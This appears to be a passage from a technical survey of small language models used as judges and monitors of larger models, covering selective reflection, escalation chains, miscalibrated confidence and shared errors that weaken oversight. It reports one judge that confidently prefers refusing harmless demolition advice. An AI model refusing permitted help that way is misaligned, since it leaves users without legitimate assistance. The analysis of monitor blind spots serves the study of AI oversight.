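Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the first has p₀ = 0.2, p₊ = 0.3 and p₋ = 0.1. Its target probability is proportional to 0.2 × (0.3/0.1)² = 1.8, and the second token's is proportional to 0.8 × (0.7/0.9)² = 0.48. The model should therefore learn to raise the first token's probability from 20% to 79% without seeing the hints.

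The trained model solved 54.8% of the 1,763 test problems, about 25 more problems than before training. Training on its own correct solutions gave 53.8%. Qwen gained nothing when it wrote the hints for itself. This is tentative evidence that a weak model helps by suggesting things the strong one wouldn't, since the differences are small.

In each training step, writing the hints took 8 seconds and testing where they led took 1,182 seconds, or 86% of the step's total time. As with the critics, the tests need known answers, so this method can improve a model on problems that someone can check, but it doesn't help a user judge whether to trust the model's answer to a new problem.

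A small model can also decide when another model should stop reasoning. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained models to state their current answer whenever it changed. An 8-billion-parameter monitor that was given only those answers and the number of lines between them cut up to half of the wasted tokens on AIME. The same base model, trained to recognise unsafe actions in a simple game, never exceeded an F1 of 66%, while a rule-based program scored over 99%. The monitor was about as large as the models it oversaw.

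### Reflecting only when the first verdict is unsure

A judge can save money by reasoning only about difficult cases. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built a judge that compares two answers and first writes a single token, A or B. Its confidence is

confidence = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

If the log-odds of the judge's first verdict are at least 5, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge writes out a reflection and gives a final verdict. Log-odds of 5 mean odds of about 148 to 1, so the judge counts as unsure whenever it gives its choice less than a 99.3% probability.

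In one case, the judge compared two explanations of F-centres, crystal defects that trap electrons and give some crystals their colour. It first chose, at odds of only 5 to 1, the explanation that put the electrons in the wrong kind of gap. The low odds triggered a reflection, in which the judge identified the mistake and changed its verdict.

The judge is Qwen3-14B, which is slightly too large to count as small. After some imitation training, it went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final verdict. Each pair of answers appeared twice, once with the judge's first verdict forced to be A and once with it forced to be B, so that repeating the first verdict would be wrong half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The judge in the last row started from the same model but was trained with reinforcement learning to give only a verdict.

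| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, first verdict only | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| CAMEL, reflects when unsure | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| CAMEL, always reflects | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 91.2 | 83.5 | 62.9 | 79.2 |

The paper's headline figure of 82.9% comes from the version that always reflects. Reflecting only when the judge is unsure keeps about 70% of that version's gain over the first verdict. But the first verdict is a weak baseline, because CAMEL's training doesn't reward it. The judge trained to give only a verdict beats selective reflection on RM-Bench and trails it by about a point on RewardBench. Selective reflection clearly wins only on JudgeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks.

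JudgeBench is also where reflecting on only some pairs saves least. The judge reflected on 66% of pairs there and wrote an average of 1,114 tokens per pair, compared with 41% and 505 tokens on RM-Bench and 33% and 298 tokens on RewardBench. The appendix that lists these token counts gives somewhat different accuracies for the same threshold (67.1% on JudgeBench, for example), so the token counts and scores match only roughly.

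### Passing unsure cases to a stronger judge

An unsure judge can also hand the case to a stronger one, which is called escalation. Suppose the small judge costs 1 unit per answer, the strong judge costs 20, and the small judge escalates 30% of cases. Every answer goes through the small judge, so the average cost is

1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7

That is about a third of the cost of using the strong judge throughout. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the small judge would accept 100 of them, 70 confidently. Those 70 never reach the strong judge. Even a perfect strong judge can catch only the other 30, so the true negative rate rises from 50% to at most 65%.

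In this example, the small judge's confidence is no better than chance at selecting which answers to escalate. The judge escalated 30% of all answers and 30% of the errors it would have missed. Escalation used an extra 6,000 units and caught 30 more errors, or 200 units per error. Using the strong judge for every answer would use 20,000 units and catch all 200 errors, at about the same number of units per extra error caught.

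Reasoning makes the small judge more expensive to run. If thinking mode raises its cost from 1 to 1.8, the average cost per case rises only from 7 to 7.8. If long reasoning raises it to 5, the average rises to 11, and the judge has to escalate 10% of cases instead of 30% to bring the average back to 7. The escalation rate can also fall without the judge getting better. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that writing an explanation narrowed the spread of a small judge's scores, and a judge that becomes more confident without becoming more accurate will escalate fewer of its mistakes.

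Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested a chain of three judges on pairs of chatbot answers. Mistral-7B went first. If it wasn't confident enough, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 wasn't confident enough either. If none of the three was, the pair went unjudged. They set the confidence thresholds so that, with 90% probability, the verdicts would agree with people at a chosen rate, such as 85%.

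They set the threshold using about 500 pairs that people had already judged. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it step by step, each time calculating the highest true rate of disagreement that was plausible given the data. For example, if people disagreed with 8 of 100 confident verdicts, the true rate could be as high as about 13%. The threshold would meet a target of 85% agreement but not one of 90%.

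The table shows results on Chatbot Arena. Costs are relative to one GPT-4 call per pair.

| Judges | Target | Agreement with people | Pairs judged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | none | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 | 80% | 80.3% | 68% | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 80% | 80.2% | 78% | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 85% | 85.2% | 61% | 0.66 |
| The same, five runs per judge | 85% | 85.8% | 63% | 2.85 |

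Raising the target from 80% to 85% tripled the cost and left 39% of the pairs unjudged. It cost almost three times as much as one GPT-4 call to run each judge five times for a better estimate of confidence, and this increased the share of pairs judged by only 2 percentage points. These costs include only OpenAI's models, so Mistral-7B counts as free.

People disagreed with one another more often about the pairs that the judges left unjudged, which suggests that many of those pairs had no clear winner and that it was reasonable to skip them. A wrong answer to a factual question is different, because a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge may have low confidence for that reason alone, or may have high confidence anyway.

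The guarantee is also weaker for oversight than it sounds. A judge that accepts everything can have high agreement, just as it can have high accuracy, so an operator would need enough known wrong answers to test the threshold on them separately. The calibration pairs must also resemble the new ones. The guarantee still held when the two sets contained answers from different models, but Jung and colleagues divided the models at random, so they didn't test whether it holds when a stronger model arrives.

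### Confident mistakes

A small model's own probabilities can be a very poor guide to when it is right. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, Mistral-7B agreed with people 62% of the time, and its confidence was typically off by 37 percentage points. A randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Jung and colleagues improved this by showing the judge examples of different annotators' choices, running it once for each annotator and averaging the probabilities. The typical gap fell from 37 points to 7.5. But a right verdict still had higher confidence than a wrong one only 63% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4 with the same method. The judge's confidence was now about right on average, but it still wasn't a good guide to which verdicts to escalate.

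CAMEL's results show how this changes as the material gets harder. The table splits CAMEL's first verdicts at the threshold of 5. The last column assumes that the strong judge is perfect and that confidence works as well in the example with 1,000 answers and 100 missed errors as it does in CAMEL's results.

| Benchmark | Unsure cases | Share of all errors that they contain | Errors among confident verdicts | Cost of each extra error caught |
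|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 33% | 75% | 3.0% | 87 |
| RM-Bench | 41% | 68% | 12.5% | 122 |
| JudgeBench | 66% | 79% | 22.9% | 168 |
| Random choice | any | the same share | – | 200 |

On RewardBench, the third of cases with the lowest judge confidence contains three quarters of the errors, so escalating only those cases would be an efficient way to catch errors. On JudgeBench, selecting cases by confidence finds errors only slightly better than selecting them at random, and almost a quarter of the verdicts with at least 99.3% confidence were wrong.

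Having the same judge reflect further fixes fewer than half of its confident errors. When Zhu and colleagues forced the judge to reflect on them, it corrected 16% on RewardBench, 17% on JudgeBench and 44% on RM-Bench. In one example, a user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own property. The judge confidently preferred a refusal to an answer with sensible advice about demolition. When it reflected, it applied the same wrong standard and defended the refusal.

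A lack of knowledge can have the same effect, and may have done so for Haiku on Humanity's Last Exam. Escalation works best when the judge has enough knowledge to detect that an answer might be wrong.

### Mistakes that judge and generator share

A judge will also be confident in a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Their starting point is a formula that removes agreement due to chance:

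similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so their chance agreement is 82%. If they are right or wrong together on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account.

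Nine judges then marked other models' free-text answers as correct or wrong, without an answer key. The answers were to 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B did better, getting 51% right while Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

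Better models may resemble a good judge more, so Goel and colleagues also controlled for accuracy. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was then between 0.60 and 0.65 for the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four with 32 billion or more. Small judges therefore seem more prone to favouring similar models, although a 27-billion-parameter Gemma judge was as biased as the small ones.

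Among 130 models grouped by ability, the more capable groups also made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. This comparison was between models of similar ability, so it provides little evidence about a small judge and a much stronger generator. It is more relevant to the judge at the top of an escalation chain, which is likely to be about as capable as the generator. In the earlier example, if that judge shares half of the generator's mistakes, it will catch only 15 of the 30 missed errors that reach it.

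Differences between models can also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weak models' labels, the strong models gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, even after controlling for the gap in accuracy. Qwen's failure to learn from its own hints fits that pattern. Jin and colleagues tested only critics from the same family as the model being criticised. A critic from another family might do better, but nobody has shown this for their method.

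### A small judge that reasons or a large one that doesn't

An operator could spend the same money on a larger judge that answers at once. Zhu and colleagues compared their judge with INF-ORM-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that gives each answer a score without writing anything. Computation grows roughly in proportion to a model's size and to the number of tokens it reads and writes. If the prompt has P tokens, the judge writes T, and writing a token costs w times as much as reading one, then

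cost of the 14B judge relative to the 70B judge = (14 / 70) · (P + w·T) / P

The table assumes a prompt of 1,000 tokens and uses CAMEL's average output when it reflects only if unsure. If only the number of operations matters, w is about 1. The last column sets w to 5 because writing is slower.

| Benchmark | 14B, reflects when unsure | 70B, score only | Relative cost, w = 1 | Relative cost, w = 5 |
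|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.4% | 95.1% | 26% | 50% |
| RM-Bench | 81.9% | 73.8% | 30% | 71% |
| JudgeBench | 69.1% | 70.2% | 42% | 131% |

On RM-Bench, the smaller judge is both cheaper and more accurate. On JudgeBench, the larger judge is about as accurate as the smaller one and may be cheaper, depending on the cost of generating text. Longer prompts favour the smaller judge, and the 131% figure falls to 76% with a 2,000-token prompt. As with JudgePanel, some of the 14B judge's accuracy probably comes from its newer starting model.

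Reasoning has less of an advantage among judges small enough to run on every output. Skywork-Reward-8B, which only outputs a score, gets 93.1% on RewardBench and 72.1% on RM-Bench. J1-8B, which writes about 500 tokens per comparison, gets 85.7% and 73.4%. With a 1,000-token prompt and w = 5, those tokens make each comparison about three and a half times as expensive.
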